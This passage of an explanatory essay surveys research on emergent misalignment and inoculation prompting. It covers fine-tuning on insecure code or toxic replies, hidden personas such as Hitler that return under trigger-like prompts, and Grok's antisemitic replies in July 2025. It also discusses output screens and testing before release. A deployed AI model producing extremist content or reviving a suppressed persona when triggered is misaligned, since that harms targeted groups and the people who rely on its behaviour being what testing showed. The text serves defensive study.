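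Tan and colleagues also put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before training examples of insecure code. The model still learned to write insecure code, but its broader misalignment almost disappeared. The same sentence also reduced misalignment from training on unpopular tastes, which contain no obvious malice. This is some evidence against the idea that strangeness alone causes misbehaviour, because a sentence about evil does not make a liking for bad music any less strange. They suggest that the model had treated the tastes as a sign of ill intent.

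The experiment closest to an irreverent chatbot comes from a separate paper with the same title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on 24,000 exchanges from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, choosing replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Adding a request for "a very mean and disrespectful response" during training made the finished model less abusive, and its replies scored slightly higher for persuasiveness. Stronger requests worked better than mild ones.

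The method is sensitive to wording. In another experiment, on flattery, Wichers and colleagues lost much of the benefit when they changed "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if".

More seriously, inoculation may hide a trait without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested it with the wording that matches Grok's lines. The misalignment rate was especially high, although the same words had not affected the original model. Even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out some misalignment. An instruction that is harmless to one model can therefore be harmful to another that was trained differently. This is consistent with both xAI's training and its prompt having contributed in July, although there is no evidence that xAI used this method.

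They also tried to inoculate GPT-4.1 against a Hitler persona. The training set contained 90 answers matching Hitler's biography among 3,000 ordinary ones, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave Hitler as their name without a system prompt, but they did so nearly every time with the inoculation prompt. When told "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never named Hitler and others did so in up to 90% of answers. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only when a prompt's wording was very similar to it.

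*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) nevertheless calls inoculation prompting the leading defence against emergent misalignment. Some prompts can still revive the behaviour it suppresses. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the most effective ones put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produced. This similarity predicts whether the behaviour will return better than similarity in wording does, so a developer could use it to check a new irreverent prompt before release.

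Inoculating a model at an earlier stage also helps but does not solve the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), one version cut misalignment outside the training subject from 41% to 17%, about the same reduction as inoculation prompting achieved.

### Checks outside the model

Whatever causes a chatbot to produce extremist replies, a company can screen each reply before publishing it. The screen should be a separate model that is given the whole thread, because "Every damn time" looks harmless on its own but is antisemitic when it refers to a Jewish surname.

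An irreverent chatbot is harder to screen than a polite one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 replies is hateful, and that the screen catches 95% of those but also stops 1% of the others. Out of a million replies, it would stop 95 of the 100 hateful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. Swearing would raise the number of harmless replies stopped, because graders tend to mistake bad language for bad intentions. When the screen stops a reply, the software could ask the chatbot for another attempt, so that after a false alarm the user would still get an answer, though perhaps without the joke.

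Testing before release can prevent some failures if the tests resemble real use. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to plain questions were misaligned, compared with 22.3% when the questions asked for answers as Python strings. A company that tested the model only with plain questions would have approved it. For a bot on X, the tests should include hostile threads, leading questions and far-right catchphrases.

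The tests should also run on the exact text that the software assembles and sends to the model. xAI said it tested its instructions, but the old block reached Grok through a software update that bypassed those tests. A final check could have compared the assembled prompt with the approved one and kept Grok from starting if they differed.

Publishing prompts lets outsiders spot a risky line, but it can mislead them if the software adds other text, as it did in July 2025. Willison's proposal to automate updates to the published prompts would reduce that risk, as long as the software published the full assembled prompt.

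### The objection that restraint makes assistants bland

All these remedies add restraint, which can make an assistant dull. It can also make the assistant one-sided if its makers notice offence against some groups more readily than others. OpenAI promised users "intellectual freedom" to explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). Four days after the July posts, Musk complained that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both "MechaHitler" and its "woke" opposite.

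The complaint about one-sidedness has some basis, since most assistants do lean mildly left. But Musk's remark implies that politics is a single line with a Nazi at one end, and Grok's answers did not fit that picture. The Decoder reports that Grok still leaned left on social issues after xAI's prompts had moved it right on economics. A developer can therefore correct a slant on one subject without pushing the whole character towards an extreme. Applying the same standard of evidence to left-wing and right-wing claims would also improve balance more than a general licence to offend.

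A chatbot doesn't have to be polite to avoid bigotry. It can swear, mock governments, insult its own maker and defend an unpopular view of the minimum wage without drawing conclusions about people from their surnames. Satire is harder, because a comic impression of Hitler uses much of the same language as sincere praise, and a cautious filter will also block some good jokes.

A company could reasonably allow more irreverence in a private chat, where the user has chosen an "unhinged comedian", than in public replies, which can also reach people who didn't ask for the joke. For example, people who had lost relatives at Hillsborough could read the football posts of March 2026, which a rule against bigotry might not have stopped.
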